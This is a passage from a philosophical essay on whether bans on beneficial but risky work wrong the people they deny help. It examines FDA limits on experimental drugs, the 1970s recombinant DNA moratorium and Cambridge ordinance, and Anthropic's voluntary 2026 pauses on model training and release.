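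Rogers accused the majority of confusing what is necessary with what is sufficient. By its reasoning, she wrote, a driver heading for a cliff would not need to brake, because he cannot know beforehand whether the car will stop in time. She also mentioned members of the Alliance who had died after failing to get drugs that the FDA later approved. Aid does not have to offer a cure, either. In 1889 Maryland's highest court said that a husband had no power to keep his wife from cancer surgery on the ground that it would bring only temporary relief.

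Rogers is right that help can count as a rescue even if it might not work. A man who holds back a lifeguard can't excuse himself by saying that the swimmer might have drowned anyway. But her test is too broad. If a patient has no approved treatment left, any remedy is "necessary" to the patient's survival under that test, including laetrile, a supposed cancer drug that the Supreme Court refused in 1979 to exempt from safety rules, even for dying patients. In 2006, Griffith asked how much potential a treatment must have before the Constitution guarantees access to it. The panel drew the line at Phase I. That is an awkward place for the line because Phase I mainly tests whether people can tolerate a drug and provides much less evidence about whether it helps them.

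It may be better to consider the ban's effect across many patients. Suppose 100 people each want a different cancer drug, and five of the drugs would eventually win approval. The real number would probably be higher, since the 5% figure includes drugs that fail in Phase I. The ban may block a rescue for up to five of the patients. Most of the others lose no benefit, and some are spared a drug that would have killed them sooner. Nobody knows in advance who belongs in which group, but it would be strange to conclude that the ban blocks no rescues, just as it would be strange to say this of a guard who turned away 100 volunteers from a riverbank when five of them could have reached the drowning man.

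So a low probability of benefit reduces the expected harm of blocking a rescue, but it doesn't make the block a mere failure to help. If an official bans a drug that had a 5% chance of saving a patient, and it would have saved her, the official has still prevented her rescue. The odds matter more in court, where her family would normally have to show that the drug would probably have worked. If a rule denied 10,000 people a 5% chance of survival, about 500 of them would die because of it, but none of their families could meet that standard.

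The majority's argument is stronger when the drug is as likely to shorten a patient's life as to prolong it. Then withholding it does not worsen her prospects, and her only remaining complaint is that someone else made the decision. Whether experimental drugs in general are like this is an empirical question, and the 5% average does not answer it for any particular drug. According to statements attached to the Alliance's complaint, doctors regarded one of the drugs as "far and away" superior to anything then available. It is implausible to deny that the FDA was blocking a possible rescue with a drug like that, but reasonable to deny it when all anyone knows about a drug is that 40 people survived taking it.

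### Flanigan's argument

In *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Jessica Flanigan defends a right to self-medication. She argues that officials who bar access to a drug are responsible for the resulting deaths in a way that companies which decline to supply it are not. The officials use the threat of punishment to block a sale that the patient and the seller have agreed to. A company that declines to sell also leaves the patient without the drug, but it is only withholding something it owns.

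McMahan's tests support her, since the FDA neither made the drug nor paid for it, but on Barry and Øverland's account the officials would be enabling harm. Either way, the argument holds only if the drug would have worked and a company would have sold it. If either condition fails, an official may have wronged the patient by overriding her decision, but he is not responsible for her death.

One reply is that the ban also saves people from bad drugs. The D.C. Circuit majority listed several that had passed Phase I and later proved dangerous. Pfizer abandoned its heart drug torcetrapib during a trial with more than 15,000 patients, because those taking it were dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo. Milrinone, another heart drug, raised mortality by 28%. Phase I trials are too small to reveal many such dangers. If a drug kills one patient in 100, there is about a 45% chance that it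 causes no deaths in a trial of 80 people, and about an 82% chance in a trial of 20.

The FDA could defend itself by showing that it saves more patients than die because of its restrictions if lives were all that mattered, but that isn't enough for someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing. If a patient chooses a drug and it kills her, the FDA has at most allowed her death, whereas it does something harder to justify when it keeps a good drug from her. This gives Flanigan an answer to a regulator whose restrictions save slightly more people than they prevent from being saved, though the answer would be less convincing if bad drugs killed 50 people for every one that a good drug saved.

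A stronger reply is that the patient hasn't really chosen. The FDA told the Alliance that with so little data it was hard to see how a patient could be "truly informed" about the risks or the benefits, and Griffith concluded that the panel had created a right to make an uninformed choice. This objection has some force, especially where a salesman is exploiting a desperate person. But patients who join a Phase II trial consent in much the same ignorance, and the FDA lets them. The D.C. Circuit panel said the Alliance wanted its members to have the same access as patients lucky enough to get into those trials. Trials do monitor patients closely, but that is a better reason to require monitoring outside them too than to refuse the drug altogether.

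The other reply is that selling drugs to patients after Phase I could make it harder to learn whether the drugs work. Fewer patients might join a trial in which they could get a placebo, and a company already making money from a drug would have less reason to finish testing it. Future patients would then go without treatments that work, or keep taking treatments that don't. This reply is harder for Flanigan to dismiss because it doesn't assume that anyone knows better than the patient what is good for her.

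Restricting experimental drugs to trials still places a heavy burden on dying people. A patient who takes a drug outside a trial fails to contribute to medical knowledge, but she injures no one, and most of us may decline to take part in research. It seems harsh to close off her other options so that she will volunteer. The Alliance also spoke for patients who could not get into trials, and denying them the drug does not add anyone to a trial. The worry about companies is more serious, because the Alliance wanted them to be able to sell at a profit. A rule that limited companies to recovering their costs, or required them to keep recruiting for a trial, would address much of that worry while interfering less with patients.

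### When the state stands aside

Congress eventually did much of what the Alliance had wanted. The Right to Try Act became law on 30 May 2018, by which time 40 states had passed their own laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Right to Try* (2018). The Act lets patients with a life-threatening disease use an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission if they have exhausted the approved treatments and can't take part in a trial. The drug must have completed a Phase 1 trial and still be in active development, according to the Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. But the Act does not require any company to supply the drug.

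In a well-known case from 2014, before the Act, a small company called Chimerix refused to give doctors its experimental antiviral, brincidofovir, for Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with a life-threatening infection after a bone marrow transplant. Its chief executive, Kenneth Moch, argued that the company would have to treat other patients in Josh's position too, which would use up money and staff time needed for its trials and delay the drug for everyone else. After a furious campaign on social media, Chimerix and the FDA quickly agreed on a small trial with Josh as its first patient, and he recovered from the infection.

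Suppose Chimerix had agreed at once to send the drug, but an FDA official had stopped the parcel on its way to the hospital, giving Moch's reason that treating Josh would slow down the trials. Most people would expect a much better reason from the official than from Moch. Moch was deciding how a company with few staff should spend its time, whereas the official would be taking help from a child when somebody else was willing to provide it. This comparison is the medical cases' clearest support for the idea that a prohibition needs more justification than voluntary restraint.

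The comparison leaves open whether Chimerix owed Josh an explanation. He could not get the drug anywhere else, so the company's refusal was as final for him as a ban. A company with a patent can also ask the courts to stop others from making its drug, and its refusal then depends partly on the state's power to forbid. Nor does owning the means of rescue always excuse withholding it. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels*, a California case, a bartender would not let a man use the telephone to call the police for somebody in danger across the road. The court assumed that the call would have cost the bar nothing and inconvenienced nobody, and it allowed the victim's family to sue. If supplying a drug were as easy as lending a telephone, refusing would be very hard to defend, but Moch argued that it was much harder.

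Few drugs have reached patients through the Right to Try Act. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. The FDA does not publish the number of patients. President Trump has said that the Act saved thousands of lives, but FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) found no support for this. Jeffrey Singer of the libertarian Cato Institute, who had backed the Act, now thinks it failed.

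One reason is that patients already had another route. The FDA's expanded access programme lets doctors request unapproved drugs for patients outside trials. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, the agency approved 17,806 of 17,964 requests for single patients, or 99%. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than the agency to refuse a request. Companies that do agree often prefer to have the FDA involved. Alison Bateman-House, who studies access to unapproved drugs at New York University, pointed out that the agency can see confidential safety data from other trials and ask for changes to a treatment plan. A company that needs the FDA's approval to sell its drug also has little to gain by bypassing the agency.

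These figures weaken Flanigan's charge against the FDA, at least as the agency has behaved recently. If the company would have refused anyway, the ban did not harm that patient. But the 99% figure leaves out patients whose companies refused, because a request usually reaches the agency only after a company has agreed to supply the drug. Some companies may refuse because they fear that a death outside a trial will count against the drug when the FDA decides whether to approve it. Such refusals look voluntary but are partly a response to the regulator. The low numbers under the Right to Try Act are also a poor guide to what would happen if companies could sell drugs freely after Phase I, as the Alliance had proposed.

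The Act's record somewhat supports the worry about lost evidence. The FDA says it did not use patients' outcomes in reviewing a marketing application for any of the 21 drugs, partly because the Act limits how the agency may use such data. What doctors learn from treating patients outside trials doesn't have to be wasted, but most of it seems to be under this law.

Supporters are still trying to widen access. *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (Rossmann, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would cover experimental treatments made for individual patients. Montana opened a route to biotech firms in July 2026, and *First experimental drug approved under Montana's new, controversial right-to-try law* (MATR, 2026) reported the first approval that September. Montana's law involves a review board, so even there the state has not left the decision entirely to patients and companies.

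### A risk that the patient accepts

The biggest difference between experimental drugs and AI is who bears the risk. If an unproven drug is poisonous, the person it kills is usually the patient who asked for it. Future patients may lose some evidence, but nobody gives them the drug against their will. A dangerous AI system could kill people who never agreed to its development, as an escaped microbe could.

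This removes one of the best objections to a ban. A dying patient can tell the FDA that the risk is hers to take, and the FDA has to explain why it knows better, but a patient who hopes for a cure from AI can't say the same about a system that also endangers her neighbours. If a state may keep a drug from a dying adult for her own protection, a rule that protects other people should be easier to justify, provided the state can show that the danger to them is real. Someone who thinks the FDA was wrong to refuse the Alliance can still support a ban on dangerous AI.

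## Recombinant DNA, 1974–1977: a scientists' moratorium and a city's ban

In July 1974, eleven American biologists agreed to put off two kinds of experiment with DNA and asked their colleagues around the world to do the same. Two years later, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on researchers at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The biologists and the council had much the same fear, that a microbe might escape from a laboratory and infect the public.

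Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. By 1973 they could cut DNA with enzymes, splice a piece into a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the new genes whenever it divided. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut.

### The letter of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed that part of the work. In 1973, participants at a scientific conference were alarmed by better splicing methods and wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a study group.

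The group published its advice as a letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). It asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

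In the letter, Berg and his colleagues asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully for a larger class of experiments, which put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also called for an international meeting and for a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that science might lose some worthwhile experiments.

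The letter carried no penalty, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists universally observed the moratorium, despite many protests. Some agreed with it, including Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who stopped experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. Others, according to Peterson (2010), *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, expected governments to come under pressure to ban the research unless the profession took the hazards seriously.

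Not everyone who complied had a free choice. One enzyme supplier told buyers, in a notice enclosed with its products, not to use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments. Many British molecular biologists depended on its funding. But the supplier and the Council were mostly withholding their own products and money. By McMahan's tests, they were therefore closer to failing to help, like the donor who telephones his accountant, than to doing harm, like the enemy who removes a net.

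Some members of Berg's group thought that even suggesting a moratorium infringed scientists' right to design their own inquiries. That seems too strong, since a scientist can turn down a request, though a young researcher might have hesitated to defy eleven leading figures in the field. But if every laboratory holds back, the patients who would have benefited lose as much as they would under a worldwide ban, even though nobody was coerced.

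### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 130 molecular biologists attended, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg drew up the list of scientists. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People. He could not come, and they declined to invite the junior researcher he suggested instead. Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate this technology wisely by themselves.

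The scientists disagreed about which experiments were dangerous. Berg later recalled that they began to make progress after a proposal to estimate the risk of each type of experiment and match the precautions to it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, while at the highest they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. The statement also recommends using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, an idea that the biologist Sydney Brenner had championed at the meeting. It says that scientists should still defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

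According to Fredrickson, only four or five people voted against the draft on the last morning. They included James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen complained that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the draft as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and set levels of physical containment from P1, the loosest, to P4. They were conditions on grants, so private companies could ignore them. This again makes the government more like McMahan's donor. But basic research depended heavily on public money, so a university biologist who disliked the conditions had few alternatives.

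### Cambridge steps in

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the public notice was a small item among a local newspaper's classified advertisements that mentioned a plan to "renovate" some space but not recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory on safety grounds. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, learned of the dispute from an article in June 1976.

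The council held two hearings. After the second, on 7 July, it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Scheffler says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work in the city. Science for the People's version is more likely to be right, because its activists were complaining at the time that less strictly contained experiments were going on at both universities. The words "good faith" suggest that the council was relying on the universities to comply and had not threatened to punish them. If so, the moratorium was less coercive than an ordinary ban, though the city had broad powers over public health and the universities could guess it might use them.

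The council also wanted a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members, and a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) gives his reasoning. He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones disagreeing, and because those who wanted to do the experiments had an interest in the answer. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutrals, since the two camps would try to win over the neutrals. He picked residents instead, including a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor and a former mayor.

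*A Controversy On Tape* recounts that the board met for five months and cross-examined experts on both sides. Scheffler describes the board as a citizens' court in which the scientists had to show "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the work was safe for the city. Meanwhile the council extended the moratorium by three months. Dalton writes in *DNA, Eventually* that the council added another 30 days when the board reported in January 1977, although Vellucci had asked for 90.

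The board recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The council turned the board's advice into law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that even Vellucci voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 laboratories to use specially weakened organisms. Universities had to check, as far as they could, whether bacteria from the experiments were surviving in their workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses. The ordinance banned research that needed stricter containment than P3. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

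Unlike the federal guidelines, the ordinance covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever funded it. It was therefore a true prohibition, but a narrow one, since most of the research that Harvard and MIT wanted to do remained legal.

### Freedom of inquiry and the neighbours' sewers

Fredrickson thinks that scientists' belief in their right to regulate themselves was the central theme of the controversy. At Asilomar, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had warned that voluntary recommendations might become legislation. Sadowsky reports in *Rosovsky Tries to Ease Fears About Recombinant-DNA Lab* that Harvard's dean, Henry Rosovsky, assured residents that the hazards of the new laboratory were "entirely acceptable". Mayor Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean lived. The dean conceded that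 he would sympathise with the mayor.

Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why people were talking only about Cambridge, when visitors came to Harvard from all over and an escaped organism could threaten the world. This is a fair objection to letting one city decide, but it applies more strongly to letting Harvard decide, since a university committee represents even fewer of the people at risk than a city council does.

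Freedom of inquiry is a strong reason not to let a council suppress research because it dislikes the questions or fears the answers, but a much weaker reason to let scientists expose their neighbours to whatever comes out of the laboratory. Vellucci kept bringing up the sewers, which overflowed into the river where he had fished as a boy. The board seems to have understood the difference. It said that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside its remit, and considered only risks to health. That made its authority easier to defend, because protecting residents from dangerous activities nearby is an ordinary part of a city's job.

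David Baltimore, an MIT virologist, had signed the 1974 letter. After the ordinance passed, he complained to MIT's provost that it forbade research the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." His complaint was consistent with the letter, which had called for a delay until somebody had assessed the hazards and written guidelines. By 1977 the guidelines existed. But the complaint also shows that scientists lose the power to decide when a restraint ends once it becomes compulsory. Baltimore could end his voluntary restraint when he thought the reasons for it had gone, but under the ordinance he had to persuade the city.

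Legally, the city may not have owed him reasons. In the 1980s, when a consulting firm challenged a Cambridge rule on toxic chemicals, the highest court in Massachusetts held that local health authorities have the final say over such risks and need not state their reasons for a regulation. That is far too lenient as a moral standard, because people whose work a city stops are entitled to an explanation. In the DNA case, Cambridge did much more than the court would have required, as the board heard both sides and published its reasons. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both praised the board's work. Meselson had also told a public forum that he was "fully sympathetic" with extending the moratorium, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban*.

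### What the restraints delayed

The Economist's *One city's concern* put the delay in Cambridge at seven months. Little of it affected Harvard, whose P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June 1977 in any case. Dalton reports that the last 30 days affected only MIT, where some P3 laboratories were ready.

The Harvard Crimson's *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976) noted that supporters of the research had promised cheaper insulin, among other benefits. If the moratorium harmed any patients, they were most likely people with diabetes. Walter Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard was one of several groups trying to make human insulin in bacteria. Scheffler writes that Gilbert feared delay under the Cambridge rules and took crucial gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological warfare. Vellucci had himself asked at the first hearings whether a maximum-security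 laboratory far from any city would be safer.

Genentech, a Californian company, announced in September 1978 that it and its partners had made human insulin in bacteria, and the product went on sale in the United States after the FDA approved it in 1982. So Cambridge may have hurt Gilbert's chances in the race, but it did not stop the competitors who won, and people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle. It is therefore unlikely that many of them died because of what the council did.

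The scientists' restraints probably delayed more research than the city's, because they applied across the country and, according to Fredrickson, nobody substantially relaxed the Asilomar agreements until the end of 1978. The ordinance may have helped Cambridge in the long run. When the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for a site in 1980, an executive preferred Cambridge despite its strict rules, because the dispute there was settled while nearby towns were still unpredictable. In neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, angry residents soon drove another company away.

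The feared diseases never appeared. By 1977, scientists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ. About 15 years after Asilomar, Fredrickson reported that none of the hazards discussed there had appeared, but argued that this should not count against the participants, who could not have known it. Some of this safety record comes from laboratories that were following the rules, so it is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the rules.

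### Blocking a rescue that nobody may carry out

At a meeting on cancer viruses in 1973, before the Berg letter, Francis Black of Yale said that if the research killed five or ten people, this "might be a small price" for the lives it could save. Watson disagreed, saying that the dead could easily be people who had no connection with the experiments and would get none of the fame.

Watson's reply contains the main argument that a ban on dangerous research does not wrong the patients who hoped the research would help them. Suppose a transplant surgeon is about to kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. A guard stops the surgeon, and the five die. The guard prevented their rescue and left them worse off, but they have no complaint against him. They could reasonably ask the surgeon to save them only by means he was entitled to use, and killing the visitor was not one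 of them.

If it is impermissible to save patients by exposing bystanders to too much danger, then a state that bans such dangerous research does not seem to take away anything the patients had a claim to. Patients may still die because of the ban, and Barry and Øverland could say that it enables their deaths. The developers have no complaint about what the ban prohibits either, though they could object to an unfair procedure.

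The argument defends only a ban that is limited to the impermissible part of the work. A guard who locked the surgeon out of the hospital for a year would wrong every patient the surgeon could have treated without killing anyone. The Cambridge ordinance did fairly well by this standard, since it let P3 work resume with precautions. Science for the People wanted a national moratorium on all experiments that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally. To defend that moratorium with the same argument, the group would have had to show that all these experiments were too dangerous, even with the best containment.

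The bigger difficulty is that the surgeon is certain to kill somebody, while a laboratory only might. Suppose, using invented numbers, that some research would save 1,000 lives but expose each of 100,000 bystanders to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, so that 100 bystander deaths are expected. As with the surgeon's leaking anaesthetic, someone who only adds up expected deaths will approve, since the research on average saves 900 more people than it kills.

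Someone who insists on consent will object to the research, because none of the bystanders has agreed to the risk. If just one in a hundred would refuse, that is 1,000 people. The research can't go ahead without putting them at risk, because an escaped microbe, unlike an experimental drug, also reaches people who refused it.

But a strict rule of consent can't be right. Even if the risk were one in a billion, a single resident could block research that would save 1,000 patients, and by the same rule nobody could drive past a pedestrian who objected. So there must be some level of risk that people may impose without asking. One way to look for that level is to count killing a bystander as *k* times as bad as failing to save a patient. The research is impermissible if *k* times the expected bystander deaths exceeds 1,000. The table shows how large *k* has to be to rule out the research at different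 levels of risk, with the other invented numbers unchanged.

| Risk to each bystander | Expected bystander deaths | The research is impermissible if *k* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

At any risk above 1 in 100, even someone who only counts deaths would want the research stopped. At 1 in 1,000, whether to stop it depends on whether killing is more than ten times as bad as failing to save. Barry and Øverland think hardly anyone would accept killing 1,000 people to save 10,000, which suggests that *k* is above ten for most people, at least when the killing is certain.

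If the 100,000 risks are independent of each other, it makes little difference that these deaths are a risk rather than a certainty. The research will almost certainly kill between 70 and 130 people, though nobody knows which ones. But an escaped microbe could instead create a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that all 100,000 people do, which was roughly the population of Cambridge. The expected number of deaths and the risk to each person are the same, yet the research will probably save 1,000 people and kill no one. Some people will find this easier to accept, while others will find it worse because it puts a whole city at risk.

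It also matters who gets the benefit. If the 1,000 people saved are among the 100,000 residents, and nobody knows which of them will need saving, each resident has a 1% chance of being saved and a 0.1% chance of being killed. Most would have good reason to accept the risk. If the patients all live elsewhere, the residents take on the risk and get no benefit. Cambridge was closer to the second case. A new way of making insulin would help people with diabetes everywhere, and a discovery would make a few professors famous, but the people living near the laboratory would be among the first to catch anything that escaped.

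With these numbers, a 1 in 1,000 risk looks impermissible if the bystanders gain nothing, and a 1 in 1,000,000 risk looks permissible. The threshold between them depends partly on how hard it would be to make the work safer. Suppose that using weakened bacteria and waiting a few months would cut the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. Going ahead without these precautions would then be wrong, even for someone whose *k* is only 50 and who would otherwise have accepted the higher risk. But a state that kept forbidding the research once the precautions were in place would have to justify the ban to 1,000 patients.

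In 1976 nobody knew which row of the table applied to Cambridge. If the later evidence is right, the true risk was probably far below the bottom row, and the experiments did not resemble the transplant surgeon's plan. The council may still have been justified in stopping them for a while. A driver who speeds through a blind junction acts wrongly even if the road turns out to be empty, and a police officer who makes him slow down does not wrong the passenger being rushed to hospital. Much the same is true of researchers who do not yet know how dangerous their work is. This defence holds only while the danger is unknown and somebody is trying to assess it. It covers a seven-month pause while a board questioned experts, but it would not have covered the same pause in 1980.

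## Anthropic holds back its own models, 2026

The 1974 letter asked all biologists in its field to hold back. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, held back some of its own work without waiting for its competitors to agree. Its critics doubt that it gave up much.

### What the company withheld

The first decision concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that turned out to be very good at breaking into computer systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) put the model's hacking ability at the level of a nation state's. In April, Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, to secure their software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

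In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further steps on 30 November. The company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the main and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people want and value. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it might last longer.

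Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the reason was that the company's misuse classifiers, which catch dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring. Several news reports conflated the release pause with the training delay. The pause affected models that were due to launch and ends when the filters improve, while the delay affected a model that did not yet exist.

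Finally, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

Anthropic also reassigned staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work indefinitely and that more than 100 others were following. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

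No government seems to have ordered any of this. The US government did order Anthropic to suspend two Claude models in June, but Amodei presented the November steps as voluntary and unilateral. There was political pressure, though. The essay came less than a month after midterm elections in which, as Johnson notes, many voters had turned against AI, and House Democrats had promised to regulate it. Anthropic may have preferred to act before Congress did, as some biologists did in the 1970s. Still, expecting a law is different from being ordered to act, and nobody had threatened to fine Anthropic for starting a training run in November.

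Companies may not keep sole control over restricted releases. Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* describes an arrangement that would give the US government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them, and oversight of who those partners are. If officials helped choose the partners, they would share responsibility for leaving others out.

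### Help that had not yet arrived

Under McMahan's tests, if anyone comes to harm for lack of the withheld models, Anthropic has clearly at most allowed that harm. Anthropic made the models, customers reach them through a service that works only while the company runs it, and none of the people who went without them had been using them.

The decisions differ in how soon the models could have helped people. A model in the release pause could perhaps have been on sale within days, whereas the model whose pretraining Anthropic delayed did not yet exist. A biologist who would have used that model next summer may have to use a weaker one for a few weeks, but she can hardly say that anyone took the better one from her. The 14-day wait mainly affects Anthropic's own researchers, and it affects outsiders only to the extent that it slows later models.

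### What a company that declines may still owe

A promise would change this. If Anthropic had agreed to deliver a model to a hospital by December, and the hospital had planned around it, a delay would break a commitment. Amodei opens his essay with his hope that AI will help cure major diseases, including some that have affected him and his family, but that is a hope about the technology, and no patient could reasonably have scheduled treatment around it.

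Anthropic's more definite commitments are about restraint. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He has told the public that the next pretraining run is on hold. If Anthropic secretly started the run anyway, it would break its word to the people the run might endanger.

Dependence can create duties even without a promise. Suppose a clinic uses a Claude model to check prescriptions and has got rid of its old system. If Anthropic switches the model off, Anthropic still only allows harm by McMahan's tests. But the clinic's patients are now worse off than if Anthropic had never offered the service, and the company owes them at least some warning and time to find a substitute. Holding a model back before release avoids this problem, so a company with doubts has a reason to act on them before anyone depends on the model. For the same reason,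 Anthropic would need better grounds to withdraw Mythos Preview from the Glasswing organisations than it would have needed to refuse them access in the first place.

Whether Anthropic chose those organisations fairly depends on its reasons. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers does not wrong the other, unless he chose the one who would pay more. Anthropic can decide whom to help, but it should be able to give the organisations it left out a better reason than that the others are big customers. One good reason to favour an organisation is that it maintains software that thousands of others use, because one repair then protects all of them.

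Some of them might be worse off. If attackers find that the large banks have fixed their systems, they may turn to a small hospital that has not. The hospital would then suffer because of Project Glasswing, but the attackers would be the ones doing the harm, and the hospital has no right to have the banks stay vulnerable for its sake. The exclusion was also fairly short. According to Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the company released a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

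Being the only one who can help matters more. Someone with the only life preserver on a beach has less freedom to keep it than one of 50 people who each have one. In April Anthropic seems to have been in roughly the first person's position, though only for a few months. If it could have protected a hospital's computers with little burden to itself, and nobody else could, a flat refusal would have looked like the Californian bartender's refusal to lend his telephone.

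But calling the police endangers nobody, while a model that finds security flaws for a hospital can also find them for a thief. So Anthropic, as the only holder of the model, had a duty to look for a safe way to share it, and a restricted programme is a reasonable attempt at one.

Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". If Anthropic's own work helped to create the danger, that is another reason to think it owed defenders something, and giving them the model was less an act of charity than a duty to help fix the problem. Another company would probably have built something similar within the year, which weakens this duty but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic did build the model.

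### If the rivals carry on

A company that stops while its rivals continue withholds little help, because customers can go elsewhere, and averts little risk, because somebody else will build the dangerous system. Anthropic has relied on this argument. In June it declined to call for an immediate pause by a single laboratory, arguing that this would change who led the field without producing the wider deliberation that was needed (Quartz, 2026).

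Anthropic seems fairly easy to replace. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead time to use for safety. If that is right, a six-week delay could use up the whole lead.

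The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate comes from the group's model of AI progress and assumes that the pretraining run waits while research and development continue. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

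Two or three days is little to gain from a 42-day delay. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a different limit on pretraining, but its analysis helps explain the figure. While pretraining is paused, a company can keep improving its existing models through later stages of training. Its researchers can also keep finding better methods, and once pretraining resumes the company can use them all at once and catch up quickly. Anthropic therefore recovers much of the lost time through its own continued research, so the estimate reflects more than replaceability.

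The 14-day wait may do more, because it recurs with every new frontier model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Using the group's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. By comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies could delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if they limited capabilities work to 15% of their computing power.

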